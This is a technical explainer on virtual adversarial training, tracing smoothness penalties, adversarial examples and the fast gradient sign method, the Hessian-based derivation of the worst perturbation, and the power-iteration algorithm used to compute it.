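# Virtual adversarial training: smoothing a classifier without labels, and the cost of finding the worst perturbation

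## Local smoothness of a classifier and how it was pursued before 2015

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a neural network so that its output stays nearly the same when its input changes a little. For each training input, VAT looks for the small perturbation that changes the network's output most, and adds the size of that change to the training loss. This compares only the network's own outputs before and after the perturbation, so VAT also works on unlabelled data. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended it.

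The difficult step is finding the worst perturbation. In theory, it lies close to a particular eigenvector of a matrix of second derivatives, but building that matrix for every training image would take far too much computation. The standard algorithm approximates the eigenvector without computing second derivatives, using a few extra runs through the network that account for VAT's added computation.

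The underlying aim, a classifier whose output is smooth around each data point, is a good deal older than VAT.

### Probabilities, divergence and derivatives

A classifier here is a function with many adjustable weights that takes an input x of I values and returns a probability for each of C classes. For a small image of a handwritten digit, x might be the image's 784 pixel values, so I = 784. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

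Measuring smoothness requires comparing two lists of probabilities. The usual choice is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and a perturbation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. A perturbation that changes them to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.368, ten times as much. The order of the two lists matters, so swapping them in the second case gives a different value, 0.51.

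Three kinds of derivative recur below. The gradient of a single number, such as the loss, lists its slopes with respect to each input value and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Jacobian is a table of slopes for several outputs, with a row for each of the C outputs and a column for each of the I input values. The Hessian is an I by I table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. Where the gradient of a function is zero, a small step r changes the function by about ½ rᵀHr, so the Hessian H alone determines which small steps change it most.

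Suppose the function has two inputs, and H has 5 in both diagonal entries and 3 in the other two. A step of length 1 along the first input changes the function by 2.5. A step of the same length changes it by 4 if it raises both inputs equally, and by only 1 if it raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. These last two directions are the eigenvectors of H, meaning that multiplying either by H only rescales it. The scaling factors, 8 and 2, are the eigenvalues. The direction that raises both inputs equally has the largest eigenvalue, so it is the dominant eigenvector, and no other direction gives a larger change for the same length of step.

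The unit of computation here is the pass, which consists of one forward run and one backward run of the network. The forward run computes the network's output from its input. The backward run uses backpropagation to carry derivatives from the loss back through the layers, which gives the slopes for every weight and every input value together. It takes a small multiple of the computation of the forward run. Ordinary training uses one pass for each batch of examples. A gradient therefore takes only one pass, however many pixels the image has. A full Jacobian takes a backward run for each of the C outputs, and a full Hessian takes on the order of I backward runs.

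### Why smoothness around unlabelled points helps

Labelling data usually takes a person's time, while unlabelled images or texts are often plentiful. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) state in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* that this can work only if knowing how the inputs are distributed helps to predict their classes. Otherwise, the unlabelled data don't improve the predictions and may make them worse.

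The most common way to meet the condition is the cluster assumption, which holds that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, credits the idea to Seeger (2000) and formalizes it so that a suitable method learns quickly from labelled and unlabelled data. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through regions with few data points, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten zeros and ones. An image exactly on the boundary between the two would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

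A training procedure can enforce this assumption by requiring the classifier to be smooth, meaning that its output changes little within a small distance ε of any training point, labelled or not. A boundary through a crowded region would break this rule at many points, so training pushes the boundary towards the gaps, where it would break the rule at few or none. The labelled examples determine each cluster's class. They also prevent the trivial solution of giving the same output everywhere, which would be perfectly smooth but useless.

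Older semi-supervised methods had pursued the same goal in other ways. In self-training, which dates from the 1960s, a classifier labels the unlabelled points and then trains on those labels. Chapelle and colleagues remark that it is often unclear which assumption this procedure corresponds to. The transductive support vector machine explicitly pushes the boundary away from unlabelled points, but this requires solving a hard optimisation problem. A smoothness penalty is more practical because it can simply be added to the loss of an ordinary neural network. Whether it helps depends on how well the clusters match the classes and on whether distance in pixel values is a meaningful measure of similarity for the images in question.

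### Random noise and derivative penalties

The simplest way to make a network smooth is to add random noise to its inputs during training while keeping the targets fixed, which was already a common heuristic by the early 1990s. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, explained that a network trained this way in effect fits a blurred version of the target function. They also noted a drawback, which is that training needs many more passes through the examples before the noise averages out.

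Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the effect of small input noise on training. The network has outputs yₖ(x) and is trained on their squared error from targets tₖ, with a random vector of mean zero and variance η² in every coordinate added to each input. Bishop expanded the outputs to second order in the noise and averaged the resulting error. The terms linear in the noise average to zero, leaving the original error plus η² times an extra term. One part of this term contains the squared first derivatives of the outputs, and the other contains the error yₖ − tₖ multiplied by second derivatives.

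The second part is a nuisance. It is expensive to compute, and it can become negative without limit, so a procedure that minimised it directly could run away. Bishop's main contribution was to show that it can go. The function that minimises the squared error equals the average target at each x, and with noise it equals that average plus a correction of order η². At the minimum, then, the average of yₖ − tₖ is itself of order η², and the second part, which already carries a factor of η², becomes negligible. This leaves the penalty

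½ Σₖ Σᵢ ∫ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)² p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the density of the inputs. The sum inside is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian: every entry squared, and all of them added together.

This expression depends on the network and on where the inputs lie, but not on the targets, so one can also evaluate it at unlabelled points. Bishop also analysed cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss common in classification, for which each squared derivative has a weight of 1/(yₖ(1 − yₖ)). The weight is 4 for an output of 0.5 and about 101 for an output of 0.99, so the penalty on the same slope is far larger where the network is nearly certain. The derivation assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. With a few dozen labelled examples, the assumption of a large dataset clearly fails, and the equivalence is only a rough guide.

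Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, used the Jacobian penalty without labels. An auto-encoder compresses its input into a hidden representation and then rebuilds the input from it. They penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the hidden representation, and relied on the rebuilding task to keep that representation from collapsing to a constant. For a single layer of sigmoid units, the penalty has a simple formula that takes about as much computation as the rebuilding error. They then used the trained layer as the starting point for a classifier. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier's test error was 1.14%, against 1.78% after a plain auto-encoder and 1.18% after one trained with Gaussian noise. The gain over noise was larger on grey-scale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs (47.86% against 54.81%).

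Rifai and colleagues also noted that the Jacobian contains information about direction, since a network generally contracts its input more along some directions than others. The penalty does not use this information. It adds up the squared sensitivities, so a network can have a modest total and still be very sensitive in one direction.

### Adversarial examples and the one-gradient method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how much a single direction can matter by searching for it deliberately. For an image x and a wrong class l, they sought the shortest perturbation r that makes the network assign x + r to class l while keeping all pixel values in their permitted range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated it by minimising c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs many gradient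 evaluations, and then searching for the smallest c that still produced the wrong class. They had to repeat this procedure for each image.

The perturbations they found, which they named adversarial examples, were very small. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, one network with two hidden layers misclassified every training image after an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. In another comparison, 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable, but none were under adversarial distortions of about 0.06. A network can therefore be smooth in almost every direction and extremely steep in a few, and tests with random noise will not reveal the steep directions.

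Szegedy and colleagues considered two remedies. The first was to penalise a bound on how much each layer can amplify a change. For the ImageNet network they examined, the bounds of its eight weighted layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful about small perturbations. The second was to train on adversarial examples. A small MNIST network trained on a constantly refreshed pool of them reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement appeared only when the researchers also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers. The result was promising, but the search for adversarial examples made it hard to experiment at any scale.

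Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, returned to the contractive penalty. They wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the network's final output with respect to its input, but judged that this required too much computation. Their deep contractive network instead penalises the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the layer before it and sums these penalties. On one MNIST network with this penalty, the adversarial attack still succeeded on every image, but the average distortion it needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107. The error on clean images also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%.

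In their comparison on a second network, Gaussian noise in all layers gave the same clean error as the contractive penalty (2.0%) and nearly the same distortion (0.099 against 0.102). Miyato and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that the deep contractive network may have failed to reduce test error much because of its layer-by-layer approximation. Keeping each layer's Jacobian small keeps the whole network's Jacobian small, but it also restricts the network in directions that have little effect on its final output. *DREG* (2026) proposes another layer-wise penalty of this kind.

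*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a search that takes much less computation. It started from the idea that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Suppose each of the n inputs to a linear unit with weights w may change by at most ε. The most damaging change is then ε sign(w), which shifts the unit's activation by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a given ε, the total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which for an image is the number of pixels.

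If a network is nearly linear around x, the same reasoning applies to its loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed with the correct label y. To first order, a perturbation r raises the loss by the dot product of g and r, and the best r then follows from the limit placed on its size. When no input value may change by more than ε, the answer is

r = ε sign(g),

the fast gradient sign method. When the overall Euclidean length of r may not exceed ε, the answer is

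r = ε g/‖g‖.

With g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the first formula gives (1, −1) and the second gives (0.6, −0.8). Both replace the optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues with a single gradient. Training already requires a backward pass on the clean example, which can also supply g, so this sort of adversarial training takes about two passes per batch instead of one.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss at x and the loss at x + ε sign(g), computing new perturbations as the network changed. They treated each perturbation as a constant when updating the weights, because the sign function has no useful derivative. Differentiable perturbations would have let them account for how r changes with the weights, but these regularised the network less well. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also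 improved accuracy on clean images. A larger network had 1.14% test error without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% with it.

These robustness figures were measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so they give little evidence of robustness to a stronger attacker. The trained network's average confidence on the examples it still got wrong was 81.4%. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, later found that training with a one-step attack can match versions that need much more computation if the attack starts from a random point, though it is prone to a failure they call "catastrophic overfitting".

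In the same experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues also tested random noise. They trained one network with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Their error rates on adversarial examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, practically the same as with no protection. Noise helps so little because its dot product with any fixed direction is zero on average, and for a random perturbation of length ε in I dimensions, the typical size of that product is only ε/√I. With 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of what a perturbation along the sensitive direction achieves, and if the change in output grows with the square of the step, the fraction is 1/784. Noise may still improve accuracy on ordinary test images, as Bishop's analysis suggests, but it leaves the classifier almost as sensitive as before along the steepest direction.

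The one-gradient method finds a steep direction only for inputs whose correct class is known, because g is the gradient of a loss that depends on the label y. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a kind of automatic labelling that copies a training point's label to the points around it, but an unlabelled point has no label to copy. If only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images were labelled, the method would supply perturbations for those 1,000 and put no constraint on the classifier around the other 59,000, where the cluster assumption is most useful. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues replaced the missing label with the network's own current output.

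## The label-free objective of 2015 and why it leads to a Hessian

With the network's own output at x as the target, Miyato and colleagues defined the virtual adversarial loss at x as

L(x) = max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. The r that reaches this maximum is the virtual adversarial perturbation. Training then minimises

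labelled loss + α × (mean of L(x) over all labelled and unlabelled inputs).

The labelled loss averages over the labelled inputs only, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

The sign of local distributional smoothness (LDS) differs between the two papers. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues defined LDS as the negative of L(x), called its weight λ and maximised the whole objective. In the 2017 paper, LDS is L(x) itself and the weight is α. A high LDS therefore means a smooth network in the first paper and a rough one in the second.

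### The virtual label

"Virtual" refers to the label, which comes from the network's own prediction. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the target for the perturbed image is that same pair of probabilities, not the single label "cat".

Miyato and colleagues justify this substitution by noting that the network's output should be close to the true probabilities when there are many labelled examples. This is a weak argument for semi-supervised learning, because labelled examples are few and the early outputs may be badly wrong. A better defence is that the penalty only pushes the network to give similar outputs for nearby points, which works even if the virtual label is wrong. If a network confidently puts a whole cluster in the wrong class, L(x) is small throughout the cluster and does nothing to correct the mistake. Only the labelled loss can correct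 it, and the penalty then helps spread the correction to the surrounding points.

Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this with two-dimensional data in their 2017 paper. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points. After 10 updates, the boundary between the classes still ran through the data, and L(x) was high for the points along it. As training continued, the penalty pushed the boundary away from these points, and the labelled points nearby increasingly determined their predicted class.

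### Which derivatives the training step uses

Training requires the gradient of the objective with respect to the network's weights. The weights affect L(x) through the clean output p(x), the perturbed output p(x + r), and the choice of the worst r. VAT computes the gradient only through the perturbed output and treats the clean output and r as constants.

Miyato and colleagues fixed the clean output mainly because they found in 2015 that doing so improved accuracy on new data. Intuitively, a constant clean output acts like an ordinary training target, and the update moves the perturbed output towards it. If both outputs contributed to the slope, training could also close the gap by moving the clean output towards the perturbed one, which the search chose because it is so far off. The clean output still changes after each update because both outputs depend on the same weights, and the next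 step uses the new value as its target.

They also tried including the derivative of r with respect to the weights, but it was "quite volatile" and the penalty worked poorly with it. Ignoring it gave better accuracy and a smoother network, in line with what Goodfellow and colleagues had found for labelled adversarial training. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, connect the volatility to the piecewise-linear layers of modern networks, whose second derivatives vanish at many points. The 2017 paper adds that the derivative takes a lot of computation and makes the training gradient noisier.

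A theoretical argument also supports treating r as a constant. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applies Danskin's theorem, a classical result, to labelled adversarial training. When exactly one perturbation is worst, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope with that perturbation held constant. Intuitively, the loss is already at its maximum over r, so a slight shift in r does not change it to first order.

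*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search finds the worst perturbation only approximately, although adversarial training seems to work well anyway. When several perturbations tie for worst, a step based on only one of them can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate, as *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* shows with a counterexample. This matters for VAT because, as the derivation below shows, r and −r are nearly tied when ε is small.

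### Why the gradient vanishes

With the weights fixed, let D(r) be the KL divergence between the clean output and the output at x + r. The two outputs are identical at r = 0, so D(0) = 0. Since a KL divergence is never negative, r = 0 is a minimum of D, and because D is smooth, its gradient g is zero there. The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, r = ε g/‖g‖, then becomes zero divided by zero and gives no direction.

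Writing out the gradient shows where the information goes. At r = 0 it is

g = −Σ pₖ ∇ln pₖ = −Σ ∇pₖ,

with one term for each class. The terms are usually not zero individually, but the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0 and the terms cancel exactly. With a true label y, the loss has the single term −∇ln p_y, and nothing cancels it. Replacing the label with the network's own output is therefore exactly what makes the first-order method fail.

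The next step is to expand D around r = 0:

D(r) = D(0) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr + smaller terms,

where H is the Hessian of D at zero perturbation. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, note that the first two terms vanish for any measure of distance whose minimum is zero at r = 0, so the argument is not special to the KL divergence. What remains is ½ rᵀHr. For a small r, this is the first term that carries any information about which direction is worst.

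The best r now follows from the eigenvectors of H. Let u₁, …, u_I be these eigenvectors, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … ≥ λ_I. None of the eigenvalues is negative, because D has a minimum at zero. Any perturbation of length ε is a mixture

r = ε(a₁u₁ + … + a_I u_I), with a₁² + … + a_I² = 1.

Substituting this into the quadratic term gives

½ rᵀHr = ½ε²(λ1a₁² + … + λ_I a_I²).

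The bracket is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on λ1, which means a₁ = 1 or a₁ = −1. A shorter perturbation would only reduce the total, so the worst one uses its full length. The virtual adversarial perturbation is therefore approximately ε times the dominant eigenvector, with either sign, and

L(x) ≈ ½ε²λ1.

In *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016) reached the same penalty by identifying H with a Fisher information matrix, which is built from first derivatives only. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses the derivation to choose perturbations of radio signals.

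However, computing the dominant eigenvector directly from H is impractical. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so H has about 9.4 million entries for each image. Finding its eigenvectors takes on the order of I³ operations, here about 29 billion, and H changes after every weight update. VAT instead approximates the dominant eigenvector with power iteration, which needs only products of H with a vector.

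### A two-class example

Consider a logistic classifier with two inputs, which computes a score w·x with w = (3, 4) and converts it into a probability p for the first class. Suppose that p = 0.9 at some input. The Hessian for this model is H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ. Since p(1 − p) = 0.09 and wwᵀ has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16), H has rows (0.81, 1.08) and (1.08, 1.44).

The slope of ln p is (1 − p)w = 0.1w, and the slope of ln(1 − p) is −pw = −0.9w. Weighted by the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, they become 0.09w and −0.09w, which cancel, so the gradient vanishes. H is not zero, even though the score is linear and its second derivative is zero, because the divergence and the conversion of the score into probabilities are both curved.

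The dominant eigenvector is w divided by its length, (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by H gives (1.35, 1.8), which is 2.25 times the same vector, so λ1 = 2.25. Moving along the other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), leaves the score unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 0. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is approximately (0.06, 0.08) or its opposite, and the estimated penalty is ½ × 0.01 × 2.25 = 0.01125.

The exact divergence differs slightly between the two signs. Adding (0.06, 0.08) raises p from 0.9 to 0.937 and gives a divergence of 0.0099, while subtracting it lowers p to 0.845 and gives 0.0129. The estimate falls between these values and is adequate for either. With ε = 1, the estimate of 1.125 is no longer adequate, because the exact values are 0.40 for the perturbation that raises p and 2.26 for the one that lowers it.

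The quadratic approximation has the same value at r and −r, so in the standard algorithm the sign depends on a random starting vector. For a large ε in this example, the algorithm would find the much weaker of the two perturbations about half the time.

The sign of r affects the training step too, since the clean output is held constant. When r raises the score, the update can reduce the divergence partly by lowering the scores of all nearby points together, and when r lowers the score, by raising them together. Neither shift makes the classifier smoother. If ε is small and both signs are equally likely, these shifts cancel on average over many updates, and most of the remaining change makes the classifier less steep. This explains why the tie between r and −r causes less trouble in VAT than one might expect from the counterexample to Danskin's theorem.

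The same model shows where the penalty is strongest. Its general form, which Miyato and colleagues derived in 2015, is

L(x) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖².

With the same w and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.031 at an input where p = 0.5 and 0.0012 where p = 0.99. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking w or by moving the boundary so that fewer inputs lie close to it. The second matches the cluster assumption. Bishop's penalty for cross-entropy agrees with the formula above. Its weight of 1/(p(1 − p)) is largest where the network is nearly certain, but that weight multiplies the squared slope of the probability, which contains p(1 − p) twice, so one factor of p(1 − p) remains.

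### Two settings that act as one

Putting the approximation into the objective gives

labelled loss + ½αε² × (mean of λ1 over all inputs).

For small perturbations, α and ε matter only through the product αε². Doubling ε has the same effect as multiplying α by four, so only one of them needs tuning. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

For larger perturbations, settings with the same αε² are no longer equivalent. In the logistic example, ε = 1 with α = 1 gives a worst-case penalty of 2.26, while ε = 0.1 with α = 100 gives 1.29. Both α and ε affect how strongly the network is penalised, but ε also controls how far from each point it has to be smooth. A large ε can reach nonlinear changes that the Hessian at x does not describe. Similarly, Abbas and colleagues note that for random noise, a low noise level with a large weight acts on the network's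 local, nearly linear behaviour, while a high noise level acts on its behaviour over a wider region.

### What a random direction would penalise

A random direction needs no eigenvector and no search, so it is the obvious cheaper alternative. Its average effect follows from the same expansion. The squares a₁², …, a_I² add up to 1, and for a uniformly random direction they all have the same average, which must be 1/I. The average divergence is therefore

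½ε²(λ1 + … + λ_I)/I = ½ε² trace(H)/I,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues.

In the two-class example, the trace is 2.25, the same as λ1, because the other eigenvalue is zero. With two inputs and ε = 0.1, a random direction gives an average penalty of 0.005625, half that of the worst direction. If the classifier had 3,072 inputs and the same λ1, with all other eigenvalues zero, the worst direction would still give 0.01125, while a random one would average about 0.0000037.

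This comparison depends on keeping the length fixed. If the noise has a standard deviation of ε in every input value, as in the analysis by Abbas and colleagues, its typical length is ε√I and the division by I disappears. One could also keep the length at ε and make α much larger. Either change can make the average penalty as large as VAT's, at least while the quadratic approximation holds, but random noise would still penalise the sum of the eigenvalues rather than the largest one, as VAT does.

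Suppose one network's Hessian has eigenvalues of 5 and 5 at some input, and another's has 9 and 1. Random noise gives both networks the same average penalty, 2.5ε². VAT gives 2.5ε² for the first and 4.5ε² for the second, so it more heavily penalizes the network with one especially sensitive direction. Once training has made the network less sensitive in that direction, another direction may become the most sensitive, and VAT then penalizes that one.

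Abbas and colleagues relate this to the older Jacobian penalties. When a network predicts the mean of a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance σ², H equals JᵀJ/σ², where J is the Jacobian of the outputs. The penalty Bishop obtained from random noise, the squared Frobenius norm of J, is the sum of all the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, while VAT penalises only the largest. VAT therefore uses the information about direction that Rifai and colleagues noticed in the Jacobian but left out of their penalty.

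This doesn't prove that VAT will classify new images more accurately. Miyato and colleagues argue that it should when the true class probabilities are about equally smooth in every direction, because a network that is much steeper in one direction must then be wrong there. They also expect training with random directions to be less stable, since the direction of the penalty changes with each draw. Both arguments are plausible, but only the experiments can show how much either matters.

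### Invariance to how the model is written

Miyato and colleagues list another advantage of VAT over weight decay, the common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. VAT depends only on the network's outputs for its inputs, so two sets of weights that define the same function receive the same penalty, while weight decay can give them different penalties.

The 2015 paper illustrates this with linear regression, where the virtual adversarial loss is ε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²). This has the same form as weight decay, but only because the parameters here are the slopes themselves. Suppose instead that the slope of a line is stored as the cube of a parameter, so that a slope of 8 corresponds to a parameter of 2. Weight decay on the slope penalises a slope of 8 by 64 times as much as a slope of 1, while weight decay on the parameter penalises it by only 4 times as much. With VAT the ratio is 64 in both cases,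 because the line is the same.

The problem also occurs in ordinary networks. If two successive weights of 1 are joined by a unit that passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 does not change the function, but it raises the sum of squares from 2 to just over 100. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, the overall size of a layer's weights no longer affects the output. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that the weight penalty then has no regularising effect. Miyato and colleagues used batch normalisation in their 2017 networks, so the problem applied to the method's own experiments.

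Later work has examined how weight decay affects training. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, conclude that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" but improves the course of training. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, find that it slows the growth of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights. The invariance argument is a good reason not to rely on weight decay for smoothness around the inputs, but it has little bearing on these effects, and a network can be trained with both weight decay and virtual adversarial training.

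The claim of invariance is also limited to the best possible solution of the objective and does not cover the solution that training reaches. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain that reparametrizing a model preserves the value of its loss but generally changes the path of ordinary gradient descent. Two parametrizations of the same network, trained with the same VAT objective from equivalent starting points, can therefore end up as different classifiers.

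VAT also depends on how the inputs are represented. The constraint ‖r‖ ≤ ε measures Euclidean distance, so ε = 2 allows a much larger relative change when pixel values run from 0 to 1 than when they run from 0 to 255, and stretching one input variable changes which direction is worst. Yu and colleagues object to the Euclidean constraint for a related reason. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the assumption behind semi-supervised learning requires smoothness only along that part. They argue that VAT may therefore smooth the classifier too much, and propose separate penalties for perturbations that stay among the realistic images and perturbations that leave them. This requires first training a generative model to estimate where the realistic images lie.

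## How the perturbation is computed and what it costs

Solving for the eigenvectors of H directly would take a lot of memory and time. At 4 bytes per entry, the matrix for one 32 by 32 colour image takes about 38 MB, so a batch of 128 images would need nearly 5 GB. A large graphics card could hold that, but filling each matrix takes thousands of backward runs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, I is 150,528. H then has about 23 billion entries and takes up 91 GB for a single image, and finding its eigenvectors takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations.

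Computing all I eigenvectors would be mostly unnecessary, because VAT uses only one of them and can tolerate some error in it. Miyato and colleagues therefore combined two old numerical methods, power iteration and finite differences.

### Power iteration

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and rescales the result to length 1. The starting vector d is a weighted sum a₁u₁ + … + a_I u_I of the eigenvectors, and each multiplication by H multiplies every coefficient by its eigenvalue. After K multiplications, the coefficient of u₂ has shrunk relative to that of u₁ by a factor of (λ2/λ1)ᴷ, and the later ones have shrunk at least as much, so the vector approaches the dominant eigenvector u₁. The method fails only if a₁ is exactly zero, which practically never happens with a random start.

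Suppose H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that u₁ is (1, 0), and the search starts at (1, 2)/√5, which is closer to (0, 1) than to u₁. The curvature along a unit vector d is dᵀHd, which is at most 4. At the start it is 1.6. Multiplying by H and rescaling to unit length gives (2, 1)/√5, where the curvature is 3.4, and repeating the step gives (8, 1)/√65, where it is about 3.95.

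If the diagonal is 4 and 3 instead, the same start gives curvatures of 3.2, 3.31 and 3.44. The vector now turns much more slowly, but this does less harm because even the starting direction has 80% of the largest curvature. VAT needs a direction that changes the output a lot, so when two eigenvalues are close, either eigenvector works.

High input dimension could be a more serious obstacle, but a classifier's H has few non-zero eigenvalues. With C classes it has at most C − 1, because H depends on the input only through the gradients of the C class probabilities. For ten classes, the first multiplication therefore removes everything outside nine directions. Without this structure, one multiplication could achieve little. With 3,072 inputs, the component of a random unit vector along u₁ is typically only about 1/55. If λ₁ were 1 and all the other eigenvalues were 0.1, one multiplication would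 raise the curvature only from 0.10 to about 0.13.

If the starting vector has equal components along those nine eigenvectors, and λ1 is twice as large as each of the other eight eigenvalues, one multiplication gives a direction with 67% of the largest curvature, and two give 83%. If λ1 is ten times as large as each of the others, one multiplication gives 93%. With two classes, one multiplication gives the exact direction. In the logistic example with w = (3, 4), multiplying H by (1, 0) gives (0.81, 1.08), which is (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling.

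Miyato and colleagues used K = 1 after finding no benefit from more iterations, though they warn that other data and models may need them. Kreyssig and Woodland also found one iteration sufficient in *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020). Their network turns a recording into a list of 32 numbers that should identify the speaker, and their penalty measures the angle between two such lists instead of a KL divergence. The derivation still works because this distance, like the KL divergence, has its minimum of zero at r = 0.

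In the experiments, one power iteration increased the distance by a factor of up to 10,000 over the random starting direction, and further iterations hardly changed the vector. Each input had 213 time steps of 30 values, so the input dimension I was 6,390. In the quadratic approximation, the distance in the worst direction is at most I times the average over random directions, and it reaches that maximum only if a single eigenvalue accounts for the whole trace. The observed factor of up to 10,000 is relative to individual random draws, not their average, but it is of the same order as I, which suggests that very few eigenvalues mattered.

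### Multiplying by H without second derivatives

Power iteration still needs the product Hd. H is the table of slopes of the gradient ∇D, so a short step along d changes the gradient by approximately H times that step:

∇D(ξd) ≈ ∇D(0) + ξHd,

where ξ is a small positive number. One would normally compute both gradients, subtract them and divide by ξ. Here ∇D(0) is known to be zero, which leaves

Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd)/ξ.

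The gradient at x is zero, which made the one-gradient method fail, but here it saves a pass because that gradient doesn't need to be computed. The right-hand side contains only a first derivative at the displaced input x + ξd, which ordinary backpropagation computes in one pass. Dividing by ξ is also unnecessary, because the next step rescales the vector to length 1.

In the logistic example, the gradient of D is (q − p)w, where p is the clean probability and q is the displaced one. With d = (1, 0) and ξ = 0.01, the score rises by 0.03, which raises the probability from p = 0.9 to q = 0.90267. The gradient is then about (0.0080, 0.0107), and dividing by ξ gives (0.80, 1.07). The exact product is (0.81, 1.08). Both vectors point along w, so rescaling removes this small error.

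For K = 1, the complete search reduces to

r = ε g/‖g‖, with g = ∇D(ξd).

VAT's formula for the perturbation has the same form as the one Goodfellow and colleagues use for labelled data, except that VAT uses the virtual label and takes the gradient at a point a short random step away from x.

### The complete training step

Each weight update uses a batch of labelled examples and a second batch for the penalty, which can contain both labelled and unlabelled inputs. The update proceeds as follows:

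1. Run the network on the penalty batch and store its outputs p(x) as constants.
2. For each input, draw a vector of I independent Gaussian numbers and rescale it to length 1. This is d.
3. Run the network on x + ξd, compute the KL divergence from p(x), and backpropagate to the input. Rescale the resulting gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d. Do this K times.
4. Set r = εd.
5. Run the network on x + r, average the KL divergences from p(x) over the batch, and backpropagate to the weights, treating r as a constant.
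6. Compute the gradient of the labelled loss on the labelled batch, add α times the gradient from step 5, and update the weights.

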